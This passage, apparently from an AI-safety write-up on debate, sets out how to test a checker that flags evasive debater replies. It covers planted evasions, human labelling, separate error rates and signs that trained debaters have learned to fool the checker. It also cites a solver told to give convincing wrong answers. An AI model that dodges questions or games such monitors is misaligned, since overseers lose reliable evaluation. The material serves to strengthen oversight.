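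The rule would need an exception for points that matter only in combination. Bob might concede a claim that looks harmless, and Alice might later combine it with another to make a real argument. Bob should then be able to withdraw his concession, as long as he answers the claim he had skipped. No published study seems to have trained debaters under a rule like this.

### Testing a checker before relying on it

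A developer should test how a checker behaves when debaters are trained against it before using it to supervise questions whose answers nobody can check. The test below uses questions with known answers, such as the physics puzzles, so that experts can label the replies.

1. **Plant evasions.** Secretly tell a debater to dodge certain questions in a specified way: changing the subject, offering a true but useless fact, restating the question, or calling it irrelevant. Have the same model also answer the questions directly, at about the same length, so that the checker can't rely on style.
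2. **Add proper objections.** Include rejected presuppositions, justified requests for clarification and fair complaints about irrelevant points. Give each one an improper twin, such as a request to clarify a question that was already clear.
3. **Have people label everything.** They shouldn't see the instructions or the checker's verdicts. Yang and colleagues' generator could answer faithfully when its job was to hallucinate, so a debater told to dodge may sometimes answer by accident.
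4. **Measure each kind of reply separately.** The lowest detection rate matters most, because debaters will move towards that kind of dodge. For honest debaters, the important figure is the highest false alarm rate. With 200 replies of one kind, a measured rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 7 points.
5. **Train debaters against the checker.** Set the penalty from the lowest detection rate, and train a second group without a penalty for comparison. At regular intervals, have people label fresh replies from both groups.

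Testing the checker only on the planted evasions would probably overstate how well it works. Kenton and colleagues told a solver to give wrong answers convincingly, and at first its output sometimes included remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Debaters that have learned to dodge because training rewards it won't leave such clues.

In the last step, the developer should report the checker's detection and false alarm rates separately, because a single combined score could be misleading. Kenton and colleagues tracked their judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guesses, and treated a fall as a sign that the debaters were exploiting the judge. For a relevance checker, the coefficient also depends on how many replies are irrelevant. Claude Opus 4's rates from Touché, where 22% of replies were irrelevant, give a coefficient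 of about 0.37. If a penalty worked and only 5% of replies were irrelevant, the same rates would give about 0.23, and the checker would seem to be getting worse when only the debaters had changed.

The most useful test compares how often the checker flags replies with how often people say that a debater evaded the question. If both fall, and honest debaters still object to bad questions, the penalty is working. If flags become rare while people find as many dodges as before, the debaters have learned to fool the checker. The developer could then retrain the checker on the new dodges and repeat the test, much as Yang and colleagues alternate between training their generator and their detector. Their method labels new hallucinations automatically, but people would have to label the new dodges every time.
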